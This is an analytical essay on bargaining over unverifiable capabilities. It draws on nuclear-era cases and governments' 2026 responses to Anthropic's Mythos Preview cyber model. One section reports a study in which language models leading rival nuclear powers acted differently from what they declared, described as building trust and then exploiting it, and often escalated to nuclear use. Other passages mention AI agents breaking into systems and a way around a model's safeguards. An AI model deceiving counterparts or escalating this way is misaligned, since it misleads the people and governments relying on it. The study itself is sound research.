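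On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but the exchange wouldn't verify what those models can do. It might still lead to the kind of joint technical work that Daley recommends.

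The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent went further, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of the guardrails or when the two sides would negotiate them.

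VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It added that President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations than the 2024 agreement, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The announced terms limit how the two countries use AI but don't provide for either to check the other's models.

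The US government was also trying to limit Chinese AI without China's consent. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sanctions are one of the costly steps a state may take when it has no deal. Bessent said competition would continue alongside the agreement.

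The dialogue is weak evidence that claims about Mythos Preview or any other model brought the two governments together, because they may have been responding to attacks that AI agents had already carried out. Bessent's concern about the spread of cyber capabilities is consistent with the claims having played that role. But Triolo thought a likely reason to use the incident channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers, and by September that had already happened. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia had reported that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

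By November, China had another reason to keep talking. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said Beijing needed to stop a spiral of American export controls.

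## What earlier weapons and experiments show

Few governments have bargained over an AI capability that they couldn't verify, so the evidence comes mostly from older weapons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq didn't have. By most outside estimates, Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades without confirming it. In 1986 American and Soviet leaders failed to agree on deep nuclear cuts because of a missile defence that nobody had built. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they help to separate the effects of a capability from the effects of believing in it, because rivals took all three capabilities seriously and only Israel's existed.

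### Iraq before 2003

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it secretly destroyed most of its remaining weapons and kept few records, so it later had little proof to show United Nations inspectors. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors returned in November and made more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

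Months of inspections found nothing but changed few minds in Washington, and a hypothetical example suggests why. An official who is 90 percent sure that the weapons exist, and who thinks inspectors would miss them 80 percent of the time, should still be 88 percent sure after the inspectors find nothing. The same result should lower the estimate more for an official who trusts the inspections more or starts out less certain.

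Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do if he kept inspectors out. He needed Washington to believe the weapons were gone so that sanctions would end, but it suited him if Tehran, which was watching the same inspections, suspected they weren't.

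Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Iraq's ambiguity was so deliberate. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she uses Iraqi records to argue that the regime struggled to disclose its past deceptions because it feared punishment if it admitted them and had trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors.

Doubt about Iraq's weapons didn't protect it from the United States. American commanders expected chemical attacks and gave their troops protective suits, but they invaded anyway. They thought their army could survive what Iraq had, while the Bush administration feared what Iraq might build later or give to terrorists. Any holder of a capability is in danger when a rival thinks it can cope with the capability today but doesn't want to wait and see what it becomes.

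Nobody can say whether doubt about Iraq's weapons deterred Iran. Iran didn't attack, but it had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988 and may not have wanted another war.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel began building a nuclear reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s. Since the 1960s its leaders have said that Israel won't be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. Historians believe that in 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing for inspections if Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced one. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper, and few foreign experts since then have doubted that Israel has nuclear weapons.

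It is much harder to show that the arsenal deterred anyone. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a book chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, lists the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 among the cases of countries attacking a nuclear power. The chapter attributes such failures to a lack of credibility, because a nuclear strike would have such serious consequences for the defender that a challenger can dismiss the threat unless the defender is in desperate danger.

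Some people think Israel's nuclear arsenal limited the 1973 war without preventing it, because Egypt and Syria tried to retake land that Israel had captured in 1967 and didn't try to conquer Israel. But Egypt's army also had a conventional reason to stop soon after crossing the Suez Canal, since its air-defence missiles couldn't protect it much further. It is also unclear why Iraq put no chemical warheads on the roughly 40 missiles it fired at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam may have feared Israeli nuclear retaliation or American retaliation, or his engineers may not have trusted the warheads.

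Private records are better evidence of what leaders believe than their behavior on the battlefield. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses captured Iraqi recordings and documents to show that Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon partly to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war. He seems to have believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, though it had never confirmed this, and that they limited what he could do. He also responded by trying to build his own.

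Israel's silence may also have helped other governments. An announcement or a test would have put Egypt under pressure to respond and would have embarrassed the United States, which was asking other countries to give up nuclear weapons. A government can find a rival's capability easier to tolerate if it doesn't have to admit publicly that it believes the capability exists.

### A missile defence nobody had built

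President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, a research programme meant to lead to a shield, partly in space, that could stop Soviet nuclear missiles. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

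Reagan wouldn't trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and Gorbachev wouldn't sign while it was free to continue, so an unproven system blocked a settlement that both leaders wanted. In the basic bargaining model, a state gets a better settlement if its opponent believes it has a capability. SDI didn't give the United States that kind of leverage, which is the kind a holder usually wants.

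Soviet records show that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) worried the leadership. Before the Reykjavik summit, according to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev warned colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. But in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, drawing on official Soviet documents, concludes that SDI wasn't decisive in advancing arms control and seriously complicated it. Soviet officials soon found ways to respond without copying the American programme. They concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and SDI did not lead them to stop investing in missiles.

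In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, although American research on SDI continued. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that December. The change fits Podvig's account, in which Soviet worry about SDI declined as engineers worked out cheaper responses, though Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to want an agreement.

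In the early 1980s, the US military planned to fake hits in tests of an Army interceptor meant to strike a missile warhead in flight. According to a 1994 investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the target would explode if the interceptor passed close by, so that Soviet observers would think it had been hit. The early interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before a June 1984 test in which the interceptor did hit its target. A rival that knew about the plan would have had good reason to doubt that this hit was real.

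### States that stop short of a bomb

Statistical studies can cover more countries than a few case histories can. Most of them examine nuclear latency, which *Atomic Ambiguity* defines as the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two ways to make the material for a bomb's core. It cites a count in which 31 states have had this ability at some time and 13 have had nuclear weapons.

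*U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) describes three ways a latent nuclear state, one that could build a bomb but has not, might influence others. One is to threaten to build a bomb. In 1973 Spain, which wanted more American protection, showed Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build one quickly. Another is to threaten to build a bomb after being attacked and retaliate with it, as a former Iranian president suggested in 2005.

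A country can also deter others by leaving them unsure whether it already has a bomb. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50 percent chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some of the American officials who were considering military action in 1994.

In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark tested whether nuclear latency benefits states. They counted a state as latent if it had enrichment or reprocessing facilities, and compared latency with records of military disputes and bargaining. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely than others to be targeted in a military dispute, and they were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

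Fuhrmann is more hopeful, based on statistical models and 20 case studies. He distinguishes between restrained and unrestrained nuclear programmes. A programme is unrestrained when leaders have decided to build a bomb and don't intend to turn back, and the project has high priority and broad domestic support. States with sensitive nuclear facilities and a restrained programme had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. If the programme was unrestrained, the facilities deterred rivals less reliably and the state risked preventive attack.

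#### How close is too close?

Latency might also help a state compel others to make concessions. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a state that wants something from Washington has a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Its threat to build a bomb isn't frightening if it is years away from having one, but nobody believes its promise to stop if it is only days away. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) finds that some states won concessions from superpowers this way but that the strategy failed for many others.

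The sweet spot arises because the state gets a concession only if Washington believes both the state's threat to build and its promise to stop.

| Time needed to build a bomb | Chance Washington believes the threat | Chance it believes the promise | Chance it believes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Six months | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| One week | 95% | 20% | 19% |

(The last column assumes that the two beliefs are independent.)

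Fuhrmann disagrees in part, because he thinks being closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, but he agrees that reassurance matters. The two views can be reconciled. A state that only wants to avoid an attack can gain from being very close to a bomb, as long as others don't think it is about to finish one, whereas a state offering restraint in exchange for concessions needs the other side to trust it.

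In April 2025, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran's nuclear technology put it in a good position to deter attacks, but that some American and Israeli officials believed the country was bent on building a bomb. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, and the United States joined in. The attacks fit Fuhrmann's warning about programmes that look unrestrained, but they also fit Mehta and Whitlark's simpler finding that latency doesn't deter, so they don't settle the disagreement.

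#### Why the comparisons may mislead

States with dangerous neighbours have more reason to acquire these facilities. Suppose latency cuts a state's yearly risk of a dispute by a fifth, from 30 to 24 percent in dangerous regions and from 5 to 4 percent in safe ones. If 80 percent of latent states but 20 percent of the others are in dangerous regions, latent states will have a dispute in 20 percent of years and the others in 10 percent. A researcher who ignored location would conclude that latency doubles the risk.

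The bias can also make enrichment appear to reduce disputes. Rich, stable countries such as the Netherlands enrich uranium for power stations and would probably have few military disputes even if they didn't. Researchers can adjust for region and wealth, but they can't easily adjust for what leaders secretly feared when they approved an enrichment plant.

Fuhrmann's distinction between restrained and unrestrained programmes has a similar weakness. A government that expects an attack is more likely to decide that it needs a bomb, so unrestrained programmes might be associated with conflict even if they do not cause it.

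Nuclear latency is also hard to measure. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that even the most sophisticated studies had too often used misleading measures. A yes-or-no measure that counts any facility would group South Korea's laboratory work with Japan's large plants, although only Japan could quickly make enough material for a bomb. With only 31 latent states in history, reclassifying a few could change a study's result.

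### Secret cyber access in a war game

An experiment avoids these problems by assigning the capability at random. Quek's survey experiment on costly signals did this for threats, but his participants judged an imaginary country from outside and made no decisions of their own. The war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, came closer to the situation of a capability's holder and its rival. It had 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts and 15 percent as cyber experts.

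Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour, an equally strong nuclear power, had seized a disputed region. Some teams learned that their country had secret cyber access that would probably let it stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some read an intelligence report saying that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own nuclear system. Other teams were told both things or neither. The teams planned a response to a fairly mild crisis, and then to a severe one in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

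| What the team had | On nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Used its cyber access in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system, own system safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Access to the neighbour's system, own system exposed | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No access, own system exposed | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| No access, own system safe | 28% | Had none | 0% |

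The teams with an exposed system are the best test of how people react to a capability that a rival has but hasn't used. Gartzke and Lindsay had reasoned that a government in this position might give way or strike first. None of the teams that had only the exposed system used nuclear weapons. In the mild crisis, 60 percent of their players said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the severe one. Some said this was because they weren't sure their own weapons would work.

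But some exposed teams protected themselves in ways that could cause a war by accident. They let lower-ranking commanders launch without orders from the top, or planned to have machines launch automatically. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyberattack disabled the command system. Under that order, a computer failure that looked like a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

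The teams with secret access were more aggressive. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system, often combined with air strikes or other attacks. A little over 30 percent of the teams without access planned such a cyberattack anyway. Both kinds of team had read almost the same warnings that the access might not last, yet players tended to trust their own access and play down the neighbour's.

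The groups were small, with at most 29 teams each if they were about equal in size, so 21 percent means about six teams and 11 percent about three. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in nuclear alerts. About nine teams with access used nuclear weapons and none of the teams without it did, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically effective. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses the difficulty of getting into such a system remotely and controlling it in secret. Schneider's archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, describes the game as one-sided, with nobody deciding what happened after each move. The neighbour couldn't make an offer, call a bluff or retaliate. The game therefore shows how a capability changed the plans of the people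 who had it or feared it, but not whether it would have won its holder a better settlement.

### Crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model declared what it would do and then privately chose what it actually did from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and counted a declaration and an action as matching if their scores were within 50 points.

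| Model | Action matched declaration | Action went further | Action was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

How often Claude's actions matched its declarations seemed to depend on the stakes. They matched 84 percent of the time for actions scored below 200, 27 percent for those between 200 and 500, and 40 percent for those above 500. Payne interprets this pattern as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

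The scale may partly explain this pattern. Limited sanctions score 20, while artillery exchanges and limited air strikes score 60, so a model that announced sanctions and then shelled its neighbour would count as consistent. Near the top of the scale, adjacent options can be 150 points apart, so going one step beyond a declaration would count as inconsistent.

Threats seldom worked. Of 285 conditional threats, only 27 percent preceded a milder move by the opponent. The rules made threats more likely to fail, because the side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory. Threats to destroy cities also counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. And a model received its opponent's latest declaration only after both had acted, so it couldn't prevent an action taken in the same turn.

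The games also leave out doubt about whether a capability exists, which matters most when the capability is unverified. Each model received estimates of both sides' forces every turn, so the doubt was about willingness to use them. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power in its four games without deadlines against the other models, but its opponents had learned that it would hold back, and it lost all four. In games with deadlines, it escalated much further and won six of eight. These results agree with the bargaining model, in which a capability adds no leverage if nobody expects its holder to use it. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

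Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like these provide data on language models, not on people. Organisers run ordinary war games to learn how people with particular careers, fears and loyalties reach a decision, and they can question the players afterward.

A model learns about nuclear crises from texts that Panda and Reddie think are unrepresentative. Famous books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their hesitation private.

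At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of Payne's games between models, while only 9 percent of the human teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used one, even in the severe crisis. This isn't a fair comparison, because the human teams weren't competing for territory over many turns. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's results are more useful as a warning to governments that ask models for advice than as a forecast of what a president would do.

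### What carries over to AI

Israel could deter rivals without confirming that it had nuclear weapons because people have known since 1945 what such weapons do. A rival only had to believe that Israel had one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that a Hiroshima-sized bomb exploding above Houston would kill about 84,000 people. A government that sees a 50 percent chance that a rival has such a bomb can roughly judge the danger. It can't do the same with a 50 percent chance that a rival's AI model can attack its power grid, because it doesn't know whether an attack would cut power for an hour or a month. Silence about an AI capability will therefore probably deter less than Israel's silence did.

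A country can also convince others that it has nuclear weapons by testing one. Seismic instruments in other countries detected North Korea's underground explosion in October 2006, and after that the debate was mostly about how large and reliable its weapons were. Other governments can't detect an AI developer's tests this way, so they have to trust the developer's results or run tests themselves.

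Latency bargains, in which a state offers not to build a weapon it could build, may be the hardest to repeat with AI. Spain could offer not to build a bomb because building one would have taken a separate, deliberate effort. A developer whose model learns to attack software as it gets better at writing it has no such obvious place to stop. The reassurance problem Volpe describes is probably harder too, because others have no enrichment plant to watch to see whether the developer is keeping its promise.

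The Iraqi and SDI cases depend less on nuclear technology. Iraq couldn't prove that it had no banned weapons, and a company that deletes a model will have the same trouble proving that it has no copies left. SDI blocked an agreement before anyone knew whether it would work, and a secret AI project could do that too. Soviet engineers could eventually plan countermeasures because they understood how a missile defence would have to work. Governments facing an AI model they haven't seen can repair their software and train their staff, but they can't easily tell when they have done enough.

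The players' overconfidence in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* applies most directly to AI, because they had a cyber weapon of the kind a frontier model might help build. Their restraint may not apply, because it was limited to nuclear weapons. In the severe crisis, most teams with secret access refused to fire a nuclear weapon, but more than four in five used the access.

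## How governments reacted to Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could watch ministries and central banks respond to Mythos Preview, although most of those institutions couldn't test its capabilities. They weren't responding to damage. As late as July 9, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that people seemed to have used such models mainly to find and fix flaws. But Anthropic may not have fully controlled access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree on* reports that unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement.

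### Warnings in April

Bailey gave one of the earliest official warnings on April 14, at Columbia University in New York. He said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He said he had become alarmed the previous Friday, three days after the announcement, when outsiders had little evidence beyond Anthropic's word and a few repaired flaws. City AM's *Bank of England* reported that he also told the audience much about the threat was still unknown, so he seems to have recognized how limited the evidence was.

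The British government soon had better evidence. On April 15, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were starting to do work that used to need rare expertise. According to The Record, they cited the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Black, writing for the communications regulator Ofcom, linked to the same results in *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications* and told those operators to follow official security advice and expect a check on their progress.

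These letters come closest to showing an effect of the capability itself, because a company with no such model couldn't have produced the institute's results. But the ministers wrote only eight days after the announcement, so they may have already planned to send a letter and added the test results when they arrived.

Officials elsewhere had to rely on Anthropic and on what the British published. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the European Central Bank quietly began asking banks about their defences, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald.

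On April 22, a British group of financial authorities and firms said the sector was prepared for Mythos and similar models, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Bailey had sounded much more worried eight days earlier. Neither statement proves much, because a central banker might sound alarmed to get firms to spend more on security, or confident to keep depositors calm.

### Who could get the model

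By late April, Britain was the only foreign country with access to the model. Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, met Anthropic employees in San Francisco and said she gained "meaningful insight" into how it worked, but she didn't get to test it. She still said its capabilities pointed to "a paradigm change in the nature of cyber threats".

The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in the two weeks after the announcement. An EU official told the New York Times that the Commission had no access to the model because the two sides hadn't agreed on how to share it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. However, the Commission couldn't enforce those powers until August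 2026. The paper adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute can't fine developers, which may have made Anthropic more willing to let it test the model.

A government laboratory in Britain, a close American ally, tested the model within a week. Seven weeks later, on May 29, British banks still couldn't use it to check their own systems, according to Milliken (2026), in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration".

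In early June, Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026). India's securities regulator had set up a task force in May to study tools like Mythos. It was worried about the confidentiality of data that firms gave to the model and the reliability of its answers, as well as about attacks that used the model.

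The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, a later model, by September. Five months of requests may have helped the agency get access, but by then Anthropic had given access to many more organisations and other developers had models with similar capabilities.

### Silence from Beijing and Moscow

Neither China nor Russia had made a major public statement about Mythos by April 22. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China wasn't familiar with the specifics and supported a peaceful and open cyberspace. One pro-Kremlin outlet called the model "worse than a nuclear bomb" in a headline, but that is poor evidence of what the Russian government believed.

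Many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run software in which Mythos had found flaws, so officials had reason to worry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the model China's second wake-up call, after ChatGPT. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said some Chinese AI researchers had privately expressed concern about falling further behind. Researchers' concern about competition doesn't show that the government feared an attack.

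Chinese leaders may have stayed silent because they doubted the claim, because they believed it and didn't want to advertise their weakness, or because they had nothing useful to say until they knew more. The timing of China's actions also doesn't show that Mythos prompted them. The Next Web noted that China began a campaign against AI misuse on the day news broke that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, but China runs that campaign every year and would probably have done so anyway. The AI dialogue that China and the United States started in September is equally hard to attribute to Mythos, because it came after real attacks by AI agents.

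### From warnings to instructions

In May, financial authorities began telling firms what to do. In a joint statement on AI and cybersecurity on May 15, the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost (Insurance Journal, 2026). Bailey was more cautious in July, repeating the AI Security Institute's caveat about simulated attacks and writing that other evidence suggested the models still struggled to operate covertly for long periods.

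The ECB made the firmest demand outside the United States, although eurozone banks still had no access to the model. On July 7, the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it directly supervises and gave them until October 31 to submit plans, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Claudia Buch, its chief supervisor, called the new models "a long-term shift in the threat landscape". Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that she told banks to protect internet-facing systems first. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone the same day, according to Reuters reporter Canepa.

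Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains that the ECB based its request on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The act binds banks, but the ECB's letter carried no fines. The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* reports that the ECB might use the plans to rank banks and press the slowest ones.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Kind of act | Best evidence available |
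|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Bank of England | Governor warned of a major cyber risk | Statement | Anthropic's claim, some repaired flaws and British test results that were only just appearing |
| April 15 | British ministers | Wrote to business leaders | Statement | Independent test by their own institute |
| By April 22 | ECB | Asked banks about their defences | Meetings and questions | Anthropic's claim and the published British results |
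| By April 22 | European Commission | Asked Anthropic for access | Meetings | The same, plus what Anthropic told it |
| May 15 | British Treasury and regulators | Listed steps for firms to take | Guidance under existing rules | British tests of more than one frontier model |
| June 2 | US president | Set up voluntary screening of new models | Executive order | Access by US agencies |
| June 12 | US Commerce Department | Barred foreign nationals from two newer models | Binding order | A disputed way around one model's safeguards |
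| July 7 | ECB | Demanded plans from 110 banks | Supervisory demand without fines | Published tests of several models |

Better evidence didn't always lead to stronger action. The ECB never tested the model, yet it asked more of its banks than the Bank of England did. This makes sense if complying cost little compared with the possible damage. Suppose each of the 110 banks spends €2 million on a plan, or €220 million in total, and the plans would prevent €2 billion of losses in a serious attack. The plans are then worth their cost if the chance of such an attack is above 11 percent. Good plans would also help against ordinary criminals, so the ECB didn't have to be sure of Mythos's capabilities.

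Regulators also worried that the models could cause harm even if nobody misused them. Bailey wrote that a flood of newly discovered flaws could force banks and their suppliers to install fixes much faster, which could cause errors and outages across connected systems.

There is less evidence of new public spending than of new meetings. Bailey listed guidance, webinars, a consultation and work on tougher stress tests. He said the Bank was considering whether the most important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility for basic services. Those measures would be expensive, but they were still only ideas in July. In the United States, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, its main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate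 AI Power* (2026). Officials may have drawn up that budget before they knew about Mythos, but it doesn't suggest that alarm had changed their priorities.

Some of the European activity would have happened without Mythos. Bailey wrote that the Bank had focused on frontier AI and cybersecurity since Mythos appeared, which is good evidence that the model mattered. But he also wrote that on April 1, six days before the announcement, the Bank had told Parliament it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests. The ECB (2026) told a member of the European Parliament in June that cyber resilience had been among its priorities since 2020.

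Bailey wrote that Mythos was the first model to show this level of cyber skill, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since made a similar advance. The AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-5.5 in April, so the British statement in May and the ECB's letter in July were responses to a group of models. Mythos probably explains why the discussion started when it did, but it is less clear that regulators would have made different demands by July if OpenAI's model had come first.

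### A dispute that began before Mythos

The US government had been bargaining with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. In late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, which let the Pentagon exclude its products from defence contracts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that he did this under two separate laws. This later led to two court cases with different outcomes.

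Both sides already had a lot to lose. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Futurism, the military also relied heavily on Anthropic's models while bombing Iran. Anthropic later said the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that estimate.

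On March 24, two weeks before the Mythos announcement, a federal court in California had also temporarily blocked the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The ruling gave federal officials who wanted to work with Anthropic in April more legal room to do so, regardless of what the new model could do.

### What changed in Washington

Anthropic briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and other senior officials before it announced Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency (NSA) got access to the model. That access put the US government in a much stronger position than the Germans or the Commission, because its own specialists could try the model.

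On April 17, Amodei met White House officials. The New York Times reported that the meeting came after some in the administration had noted the model's potential to wreak havoc on computer systems. According to The Next Web, he met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that month. The April 17 meeting is probably the clearest effect of Mythos on the U.S. government. Military reliance on Claude and the March injunction also gave officials reasons to talk to Anthropic, but those reasons had existed for weeks, and neither explains why officials were discussing the threat to computer systems.

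The Pentagon didn't soften its position on the contract. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, called Mythos a "separate national security moment". By treating the two separately, the government could benefit from the model without giving way on the contract.

A simple example shows how this weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Suppose access to the model is worth 30 to the government, and accepting Anthropic's two restrictions would reduce that value by 10. If Anthropic offered the model only if the government accepted them, the government would gain 20 by agreeing. But if government agencies can already use the model, the government gets the full 30 without accepting the restrictions. Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos, and nobody has reported that it asked for a concession on the Pentagon contract in return.

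Refusing the NSA would have been risky for Anthropic. The company had said that defenders needed the model urgently, so withholding it from its own government's experts would have been awkward. The US government also had legal powers over the company, as it showed in June. A developer can have little leverage over its government even when it has a capability that the government badly wants.

The government began to influence who else could use the model. Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to about 120. At the end of April the White House opposed this, according to an unnamed official who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and whose comments were relayed by The Next Web. The official cited the risk of misuse and said Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own work. Anthropic denied the claim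 about computing power. Meanwhile, White House staff were drafting an order that would let federal agencies get around the Pentagon's designation, so that more of the government could use Mythos.

On June 2 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, after postponing a signing in May. According to the Stimson Center, the order created a clearinghouse through which the government could screen selected models for up to 30 days before release. RUSI describes the arrangement as voluntary and says a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos the same day as the order.

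The Stimson Center attributes the order to Mythos because the administration had favored a hands-off approach to AI until then. The timing supports this, but the order took two months to appear, so it could also reflect GPT-5.5 and lobbying by other companies. It also covered every developer whose models passed the threshold. Internal drafts from before and after April 7 would help show how much Mythos changed the order.

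### The June directive

The government next restricted two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had safeguards against dangerous uses, and anyone could buy access to it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

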